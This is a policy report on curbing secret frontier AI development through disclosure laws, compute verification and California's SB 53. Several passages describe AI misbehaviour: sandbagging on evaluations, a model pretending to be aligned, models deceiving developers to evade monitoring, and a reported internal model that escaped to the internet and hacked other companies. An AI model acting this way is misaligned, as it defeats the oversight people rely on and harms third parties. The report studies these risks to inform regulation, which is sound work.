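# Regulating secret AI development through transparency and compute-verification requirements

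## What secret AI development is and what a rule against it must do

In secret AI development, a company or state builds or uses advanced artificial intelligence and conceals the work from people with a claim to know about it. Ordinary commercial secrecy is rarely controversial for most products. It is more worrying for systems that match or exceed human experts, because whoever secretly had one could make decisions that greatly affect everyone else before others could object. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose some of what they do, and the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect. Researchers have also proposed ways to check on developers and governments that do not want to be open about their work.

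The two main kinds of remedy are transparency requirements and compute verification. A transparency requirement is a duty to disclose facts about AI development to the public, a regulator or another state. Compute verification means checking by physical or technical means what an owner does with its AI chips, without relying on the owner's word.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. In this report, it means an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, a demanding definition that Daniel Kokotajlo gives in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). A model that beats most programmers but not the best ones would not qualify, so a rule that took effect only once AGI existed would take effect very late.

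A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Capability is harder to measure than computation, so California SB 53 (2025), a disclosure law for large AI developers, defines the term by the amount of computation used in training. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic operations a chip performs. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages.

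Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages, the first of which, pre-training on a very large body of data, takes the most computing. Anyone who has the weights can then run the model. Running a single copy takes little hardware compared with training, which is why *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as extremely difficult to find out which computers are running one.

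Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system already performs tasks, but only for the people who built it. In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so the statute has to cover internal use in separate provisions. The distinction matters a good deal if Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, are right that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies developing them.

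Compute means the computing work that training and inference require, and also the chips that perform it. Since chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares chips by their highest rated speed on arithmetic of at least 8-bit precision. By that measure, about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100, so the 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic equal about 870,000 H100e. The world's total had passed 15 million H100e by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide margins of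 error.

### Who hides the work, and from whom

The simplest case is a company that keeps its work secret from the public and its regulator. Outsiders learn about a released product because customers report faults, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Internal use produces none of this information, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. They describe the problem as circular, since regulators need information to oversee a company but can compel it to share that information only through oversight. Other dangerous industries avoid this problem by involving the state early. Nuclear regulators in the United States keep inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. A legislature could require similar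 early access for AI, and a regulator with legal powers over the company could then demand documents, question staff and punish lies.

Government oversight powers are much less useful when the government is helping to keep the secret. A company and the executive branch might agree, each for its own reasons, to hide a project from the legislature and the public. A report filed with a government department would then go to one of the parties hiding the project. AI Futures Project cites the precedent of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. To counter this kind of secrecy, a disclosure rule has to reach someone outside the executive branch: the public, a legislature, a court, outside scientists, or employees with a protected right to speak.

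Secrecy between states is a different problem. Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while it was still hidden from Congress, so a foreign rival may know more about a secret project than the domestic public does. But a state cannot subpoena another state's engineers. To check that the other side is keeping an agreement to limit AI, a government has to rely on espionage, satellites and whatever inspections the other side will accept. The other side has good reasons to refuse some inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, because even basic facts such as the location and size of a computing site can reveal strategic information.

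A project can be secret in one of these senses and open in another. For example, the owner of a data centre may have disclosed everything to its government but nothing to its neighbours.

### What there is to hide

Developers can conceal several different things, and a rule that exposes one may leave the others hidden. Of these, a training run leaves the most physical evidence. A large run occupies many chips for weeks, and those chips need a building, electricity and cooling.

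The resulting model's capabilities leave no such mark, so an inspector might know to the hour when a training run took place but not whether it produced a mediocre model or an exceptional one. Tests help if the developer hands over the right model and the model performs as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues use the term "sandbagging" for a system that performs below its true ability in an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party.

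A third matter is how the company uses the model. It can offer customers a version behind content filters while another version, trained to comply with any request, writes code on the company's own servers and launches new training runs. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems change more steadily than products, because no release date forces the company to fix a version. A risk assessment written in March may be out of date by May. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI, would also begin with internal use, and outsiders might see none of it.

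Algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that yield a more capable model from the same compute, is the hardest part of AI development to detect. It may consist of a few pages of mathematics or a change to some code. Sastry and colleagues note that inventing the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took no more data or compute than researchers already had. Such ideas also spread easily, and Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, accordingly treats research as a separate problem and lists 28 candidate mechanisms, only some of which involve chips.

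### The four tasks of enforcement

Suppose a government bans training runs above a certain size unless developers give notice, and a warehouse on its territory starts to draw 130 megawatts. A grid operator notices the load and reports it. This detection establishes very little so far, because the building might house a legitimate cloud business or chips that run finished models for paying customers.

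The next task is to prove that the chips inside trained a model and that the training exceeded the limit. The evidence needed depends on who has to be convinced. An intelligence service can act on a probability, but a court wants records and witnesses that the defence can challenge, and the service may refuse to reveal how it got its information.

Someone must then work out who committed the breach, and it may not be the owner of the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A developer can also rent chips in another country or through an intermediary.

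The last step is the consequence, which might be a fine, an order to stop, the loss of access to chips or, between states, sanctions or worse. Sastry and colleagues reserve the word "enforcement" for this ability to respond to violations and put the earlier steps under "visibility". This report uses "enforcement" for all four steps, because a scheme that fails at any of them fails to enforce the rule. Even perfect surveillance will not deter a developer that does not mind being seen if nobody has the power to act, and a heavy statutory penalty has no effect if nobody can show who broke the law. The report tests every law, technical design and plan below for detection, proof, attribution and consequence.

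Verification can also build confidence, which the UN board lists alongside detection and deterrence. An honest party may want to show a suspicious rival that it is keeping its word. A mechanism can do this well and still be poor at catching a cheat, who would do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

### Why regulators reach for compute

Most proposals would regulate AI development through the chips it uses. Sastry and colleagues made the fullest early case for this approach in 2024, and the UN board's brief condenses that case into five properties.

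Compute is *necessary* for frontier training. The amount used has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase in total. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability, so developers who want to reach a capability first need more compute than those willing to reach it later.

Large-scale AI development is *detectable* because it needs thousands of chips in one place and the power to run them. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 of the chips draw about 130 megawatts, the figure given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That load is conspicuous, but a state could stay off the grid by building a reactor for the data centre, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international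 agreements, rates a facility of this size as difficult to conceal but does not rule it out. Underwater sites and training spread over many small clusters would be even harder to find, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Detection also gets harder over time, because each year chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. At that rate, the computing that takes 130 megawatts today would take a little over 30 in three years.

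Compute is *excludable* because whoever possesses a chip can disconnect a user, and two users cannot occupy the same capacity at once. An authority that controls access to chips can punish violations it finds by withdrawing that access. Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Its supply is also *concentrated*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A verification system therefore needs the cooperation of only a few firms, at least for chips not yet made.

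Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI on the same properties, except necessity. Compute scores high on all four. Algorithms score low on detectability and excludability, and a trained model scores low on detectability and quantifiability. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they fit the list of things a developer might hide. Tracking compute is a good way to find a training run but a poor way to find a clever method or a dangerous ability.

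### From chips to a training total

Quantifiability is what allows a law to set a threshold. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives the calculation for cases where the developer has not published a total:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, because chips sit idle for part of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, the total is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about 1/12,000 of California's threshold.

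The same calculation works in reverse. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. At 30% they need 39 days, and at 50% they need 23. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates can therefore judge with some confidence whether a cluster could have crossed that threshold. Establishing whether it did takes a developer's honest records or one of the technical designs for checking what a chip has computed, because the chips may have been serving customers that month.

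A training total also omits much of what a secret project would do. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how regulation treats inference, finds that every threshold regime it surveys attaches duties to training compute and none to inference. It cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capability from below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on inference. With the last technique, repeated attempts and longer reasoning may reduce the training needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. None of the surveyed thresholds counts the extra inference compute. A 10^24 FLOP training run takes 1,000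 H100s about a month, on a little over one megawatt.

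## The 2025 case against training AGI in secret

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published an argument against developing AGI in secret. He argues that a company could probably train AGI in secret, that its leaders would want to, and that this would endanger everyone else even if the leaders meant well. Most of these claims are predictions, and some have stronger evidence than others.

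### From a hidden model to two harms

Kokotajlo starts from a guess that companies already typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after they first have it. He offers no data for the figure. How much the delay matters depends on how fast models improve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports in its 2026 recommendations on automated AI research that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a model three months ahead of the public ones handles tasks about a third longer, and a model nine months ahead handles tasks almost two and a half times as long. If AI systems took over the research and the doubling time fell to one month, a model six months ahead would handle tasks 64 times as long.

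Kokotajlo expects leaders to stay silent for longer as the stakes rise. They would fear a public backlash and expect competitors who found out to race harder. Privately, they might also fear that the government would stop or slow the project. The secret would also become easier to keep, because companies are tightening security and separating teams from each other, and AGI would do much of the research that now takes human staff. Kokotajlo contrasts this with Google's Maven project to analyse military drone footage and its Dragonfly project to build a censored search engine for China, which both involved more people.

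He does expect the company to tell the White House, even if its leaders are acting against everyone else's interests. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. But if the company had already persuaded the president that it needed help keeping the technology from China, a whistleblower would look like a traitor. The White House could then help suppress or discredit leaks, and it would bring in few outside experts because each one might leak information.

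Training AGI in secret would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the system was aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would read the reports and decide which warnings to act on. They might have to decide whether to retrain a system at great expense to make its reasoning understandable, or what to do if it was only pretending to have the right goals. Kokotajlo recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations to settle them, because nobody knows of laws that predict which goals a neural network will acquire in training.

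The first harm Kokotajlo infers is loss of control. Some alignment failures leave a system willing to let people find and fix the fault, while others lead it to prevent them. A single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, and Kokotajlo expects hurried, automated development to produce at least a few. He thinks a secret project would most likely end with a superhuman AI that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is aligned. His probabilities for this are not very helpful, because they add up to 95% and refer to a "Type 0" and a "Type 6" that do not appear in his list of outcomes.

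The second harm, concentration of power, could occur even if the alignment work succeeded. A handful of people would command an obedient superhuman workforce, which they could use to take over the US government. Kokotajlo also describes a smaller temptation, in which leaders who fear being tried for their earlier reckless decisions ask their AI how to avoid a trial. This part of the argument assumes only that AGI would be very powerful and that its controllers could be tempted to misuse it, so someone who doubts that AI will escape its makers' control can still accept it.

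### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo once thought openness was more dangerous than secrecy. He expected openness to set off an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power, and he thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. By 2025 he had concluded that the race was happening anyway and that rivals would move about as fast as they could whatever anyone announced. He had also come to believe that even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power.

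Kokotajlo bases his claim about rivals on the Manhattan Project, which he says Stalin knew more about than Congress did. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to learn of an American AGI project too, through spying and hacking, so secrecy would instead keep the American public and its representatives uninformed. One case from the 1940s is weak evidence for a forecast about modern espionage.

He also came to think his earlier idea of openness was too simple, because a company has options between publishing a model's weights and code and telling nobody anything. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can criticise the people making the hard decisions. Under this compromise, scientists can study the models and the company's safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but terrorists still cannot get the weights.

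### The remedies and who could notice a breach

Kokotajlo says he is more confident in this diagnosis than in any particular policy. His first recommendation is that chief executives declare in public that training AGI in secret, if it turns out to be possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. The others could begin as voluntary commitments and become regulations or executive orders:

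- Once its models reach a stated score on agreed benchmarks, a company posts its best internal results on all the capability measures of interest.
- It gives at least ten thousand outside researchers, such as academics, monitored access to every model it is still using internally. They can send the model queries to look for faults and do alignment research, but they do not receive its weights.
- It publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites public comment.
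- It encourages employees to post their own views of the safety case, including critical ones, without having the company vet them.

Six months earlier, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball had made four proposals in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and looked for measures both could support. First, a company that observes a major new capability would tell the public about it, but would not have to reveal how it was achieved. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the disclosure without naming the company. Second, companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Third, they would publish safety cases, which could be redacted and would not need a regulator's approval. Fourth, whistleblowers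 would have protections modelled on those in SB 1047.

They do not explain how anyone would catch a company that broke these rules. For each rule, the table lists the most likely breach and the people who could see it.

| Measure | What would count as a breach | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's promise | Training AGI without telling the public | Project staff and any officials the company has briefed |
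| Internal scores above a threshold | Passing the threshold and publishing nothing, or leaving out the best result | Staff who run or read the tests |
| Access for 10,000 researchers | Refusing access, withholding a model or supplying a weaker version | Researchers, if the company refuses them; otherwise staff |
| Public safety case | Publishing none, letting it go out of date or making false statements | Anyone, if it is missing; researchers with access, for claims they can test; staff, for the rest |
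| Staff freedom to criticise | Vetting posts or punishing their authors | The employees concerned |
| Notice of a new capability | Observing a major capability and not reporting it | Staff, or a government institute that tests the model itself |
| Published training goals | Publishing none, or training towards different goals | Anyone, if they are missing; users who see odd behaviour; staff |
| Whistleblower protection | Retaliating against an employee who reports a danger or a violation | The employee, who can then tell a court or regulator |

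Outsiders can tell when a document is missing, but usually only an employee would notice that a document is false or that a model is hidden. Free speech for staff and protection for whistleblowers therefore support all the other measures. Both help much less if the few employees who know about a model are loyal to the project, or if the company can find out who talked.

A company could also satisfy several of the rules without revealing much. If publication depends on a benchmark score, a company can avoid publishing by not running the benchmark, unless the rule also sets a testing schedule. Ball and Kokotajlo would judge whether a capability is "major" by the company's own safety plan, so a company could write a plan under which very little counts. Anonymous notices would protect commercial secrets, but the public would learn that somebody had a dangerous capability without knowing whom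 to question. The proposals set no penalties, though a chief executive who broke a public promise would lose some reputation and perhaps some employees.

The best argument for the researcher-access rule is that many more people would examine the safety cases and the models. Kokotajlo estimates that his measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to bear on them, although he accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions. Existing access is much more limited. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post by a staff member of the evaluation group METR, describes METR's first embedded exercise in testing a company's defences. Only one METR employee was allowed to know about it, and for three weeks he had to hide its progress from his own manager. The post favours letting outsiders see practically all AI research, as Kokotajlo's group proposed in its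 later AI 2040 plan. Researchers at competing companies, who know best what to look for, could then point out a breach as it happened.

### Could a company keep the secret?

Kokotajlo's argument depends on secret development at this scale being feasible. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible. Unlike Kokotajlo, the post claims that companies now rarely have internal models much better than their public ones. It predicts that this will change once a company gains more from using its best model for research than from selling it to millions of people.

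The motives for secrecy are mostly the ones Kokotajlo names, with a few additions. A company might fear that its government would nationalise it, or that a foreign state would steal the model and quickly catch up. National security officials might also want secrecy, as they usually do for large military projects.

The post argues that AI workers would make a secret project easier to hide, in response to the usual objection that hundreds of people would have to know and some of them would talk. Its thought experiment describes a researcher on a secret North Korean project who cannot leave the site, takes regular polygraph tests and has every conversation monitored. Such measures are expensive and make people less productive, but they would cost very little to apply to AI workers, because a company can already record everything a model reads and writes, question it as invasively as it likes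 and erase its memory. The company could replace many of its junior researchers with AI and move those researchers to other teams, since a wave of departures would look suspicious. It could also use AI to monitor internal computers for signs of whistleblowing and to keep likely leakers off sensitive projects.

Money is a harder problem, since companies attract investors by showing them popular products. The post estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, a range too wide to be much use, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have funded projects of that size before. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in current money, the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But those investors knew what they were funding. An AI company could get around this problem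 by selling weaker models to the public, or by selling limited access to its best models at a high price to a few customers, such as quantitative trading firms.

An employee who did raise the alarm might not be believed. An announcement that AI had begun to speed up research dramatically would look like the industry's usual hype, though news that a model had caused real damage would probably carry more weight. An outsider might work out that a company had far more inference capacity than its customers could be using, but only with figures on its models and traffic that companies do not publish. Observing the data centres would not help much, since those that serve customers look the same as those that run AI researchers. One commenter on the post suggested that a whistleblower would need hard evidence, such as logs of a model doing research by itself or a large set of internal messages. The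 reply conceded that credible warnings were somewhat more likely than the post had assumed, and advised potential whistleblowers to plan in advance whom to contact and what to show them.

These obstacles to detection matter most if the intelligence explosion is short. A company that needed only a few months could build the data centres openly beforehand, for ordinary commercial reasons, and finish before anyone had pieced the evidence together. If it needed several years, it would have to keep raising money and explain why its public models were falling behind its rivals'. A long secret would also be harder to keep because other companies might reach the same capabilities and announce them.

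### What rivals would gain from disclosure

Another objection is that secrecy is possible but openness would do more harm. Competitors learn from a published score that a capability is within reach. The score may also hint at how to get there and helps them raise money. Ten thousand researchers with access to an internal model could leak its outputs, and rivals could train their own models on those outputs, a technique called distillation. Open-weight projects, which let anyone download their models, would also benefit and would pass on what they gained to people who might misuse it.

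Kokotajlo accepts that disclosure would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but he thinks people exaggerate the harm. If rivals are already racing as hard as they can, an announcement cannot speed them up much. China's government would probably know about the project anyway, and a safety case contains little that helps anyone build a better model. He adds that the project's leaders and the executive branch will be especially prone to overstate the danger of disclosure, and both would have an interest in secrecy.

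These replies work better for China than for other American companies, which have no intelligence services to tell them what a competitor is doing. The 2024 version of the proposal deals with part of the problem, since it would disclose a capability but not the method. IFP also considers the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable. It argues that most frontier companies in both countries probably already understand the general technical measures, though it makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. A company could slow distillation, but not stop it, by limiting how much each researcher may extract and checking samples of their use.

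The dispute depends partly on how much disclosure would speed up rivals, which nobody has measured, and partly on what the leading company would do with its lead. Helping competitors catch up does real harm if the company would have spent an extra six months making its system safe, but the public loses very little from disclosure if the company would have used that time to extend its lead.

### Later proposals, from spending reports to a ban

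A simpler disclosure rule would require each company to publish its daily spending on compute, audited and broken down into training and inference. The rule would also cover chips rented through intermediaries. Supporters argue that spending is far easier to define than risk, and that listed companies already publish audited accounts of their cash flow. Competitors and the public would watch for a sudden rise, and executives who reported false figures would face severe penalties. Supporters want rivals to catch up when one company pulls ahead, which is the outcome critics of Kokotajlo's plan fear. The main weakness is that a company could switch its chips from serving customers to internal research without spending more. To hide the switch, it would have to misreport the breakdown, and auditors would notice only if they understood its workloads well enough. The figures also wouldn't reveal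 a better algorithm that needed no extra compute.

IFP would ask companies to publish much more than this but would make little of it compulsory. Its list includes the difference in performance between internal and public models, how companies divide compute between tasks, and how often people review AI's work. Publishing these would show how large Kokotajlo's gap is, but IFP recommends against a legal duty to disclose them. It wants Congress to legislate only on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

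Two federal bills that IFP discusses would come closer to covering the secret project that Kokotajlo fears. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Confidential reports to a department are of limited use if the White House is in on the secret. Existing state laws require less. By IFP's account, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose a 2026 incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

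Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have developers publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator to review them. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that evaluators work within AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and included them among five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. An evaluator with that much access could notice a hidden model or a false safety case; in the table, detecting these falls mostly to staff. But while the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it, and a developer that wanted to conceal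 something would not start it.

The speed limit would be hard to check without such people. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving its successors. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. Researchers could break the promise by running the new model on the company's own servers during those two weeks, and nobody outside could see it.

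All of these plans would allow a company to build AGI if it followed the rules, but a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid building it. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also prohibit systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Advanced development would pause until a new federal agency had set rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

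This definition is broader than Kokotajlo's, which requires a system to equal the best human experts at every cognitive task. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having traits the bill would ban. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Joey Cappelletti of the Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Stanton writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that AI legislation could still meet a cool response from the White House.

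A ban would also give a company that already had AGI a strong reason to hide it. Under a disclosure rule, a developer that admits to having AGI has complied and can go on working. Under the bill, the same admission could end the company and send its leaders to prison. The new agency would have to find hidden projects itself. The summary says the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life, but it doesn't explain how the agency would learn of undeclared ones.

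## California's SB 53: a disclosure law enforced by the attorney general

California already has a law that applies to some unreleased AI models. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to draft a policy framework for frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then introduced SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure. The largest developers must now publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. They do not have to tell anyone that they have trained a model unless they release it.

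### Who must disclose what

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, divides developers into two classes. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework or report on internal use, and only they face the civil penalty for breaking the disclosure rules. The revenue test suits companies that sell AI much better than it suits secret projects. A laboratory that spent billions of dollars of investors' money on training and sold nothing would have no revenue and would escape most of the law.

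Many of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This list covers the loss of control that Kokotajlo fears. It covers his other concern, a few people using an obedient AI to gain power, only if they do so through one of the listed acts. It doesn't cover rapid automated AI research as such.

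The safety framework must explain how the company handles these risks, including which capability thresholds it uses, how it involves outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews those risks before it releases a model or uses one "extensively" (which the Act does not define) internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

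When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

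All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

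The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years. An investigator could therefore ask for a redacted passage years after publication. The retention rule covers only published documents, not the confidential summaries about internal use.

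### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model on 1 March, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its engineers use the model for six months to write code and design experiments, but no customer ever uses it. At the end of August, the engineers replace it with a better one.

A developer that uses a model only internally never has to issue a release report, because the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. It could also give outside evaluators access without triggering the report, since the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. The state would have to rely on the internal-use summaries, and it might receive two in six months. If the developer had chosen an annual schedule and nobody had challenged it as unreasonable, it could retire the model before the first summary was due.

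The Act also does not specify what a summary must contain, so the developer need not name the model, give its test scores or state how much compute went into it. An official could read that internal use poses a low risk without learning that the company has a model far ahead of anything on sale. If the company has made no assessment, it has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaching its own framework.

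| Duty | Does it apply here? | What the state learns | What the public learns | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of training | There is no such duty | Nothing | Nothing | There is no breach to find |
| Safety framework | Yes | The company's general approach | The same | Anyone can see that it is missing; staff can see the company ignoring it |
| Release report | No | Nothing | Nothing | There is no breach to find |
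| Summary of internal-use risk | Yes, for any assessment made | What the company puts in the summary | Nothing, because the summary is exempt from public-records requests | Officials may notice a missed date; staff or internal records could expose a false summary |
| Incident report | Only if one of the four kinds occurs | A short description and why the incident qualifies | At most, anonymous and aggregated information in an annual report from 2027 | Staff, victims or members of the public can report it |

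The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies throughout the six months, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A chief executive who told reporters that the model was safe, knowing that it was not, would break the law, but it would be legal never to mention the model.

### Employees, penalties and federal secrets

Outsiders cannot check a confidential summary, so the law depends heavily on employees. It gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific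 and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a court for a temporary order. If the employee proves that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, withholding each report from anyone accused in it.

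Critics have objected that late amendments narrowed whistleblower protection. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, records that the Assembly substantially amended the bill on 5 September 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September. The enacted definition of a covered employee is narrow, and an engineer who trained a hidden model, or a researcher who used it every day, would not qualify unless their job included managing the model's risks. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of legal violations. But secretly training a very capable model is not a violation, so an engineer who thought it dangerous might have nothing unlawful to report. SB 53 also does not protect employees who take their concerns to a newspaper.

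Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit would also bring publicity and a demand for documents, which a secretive company may fear more than the fine.
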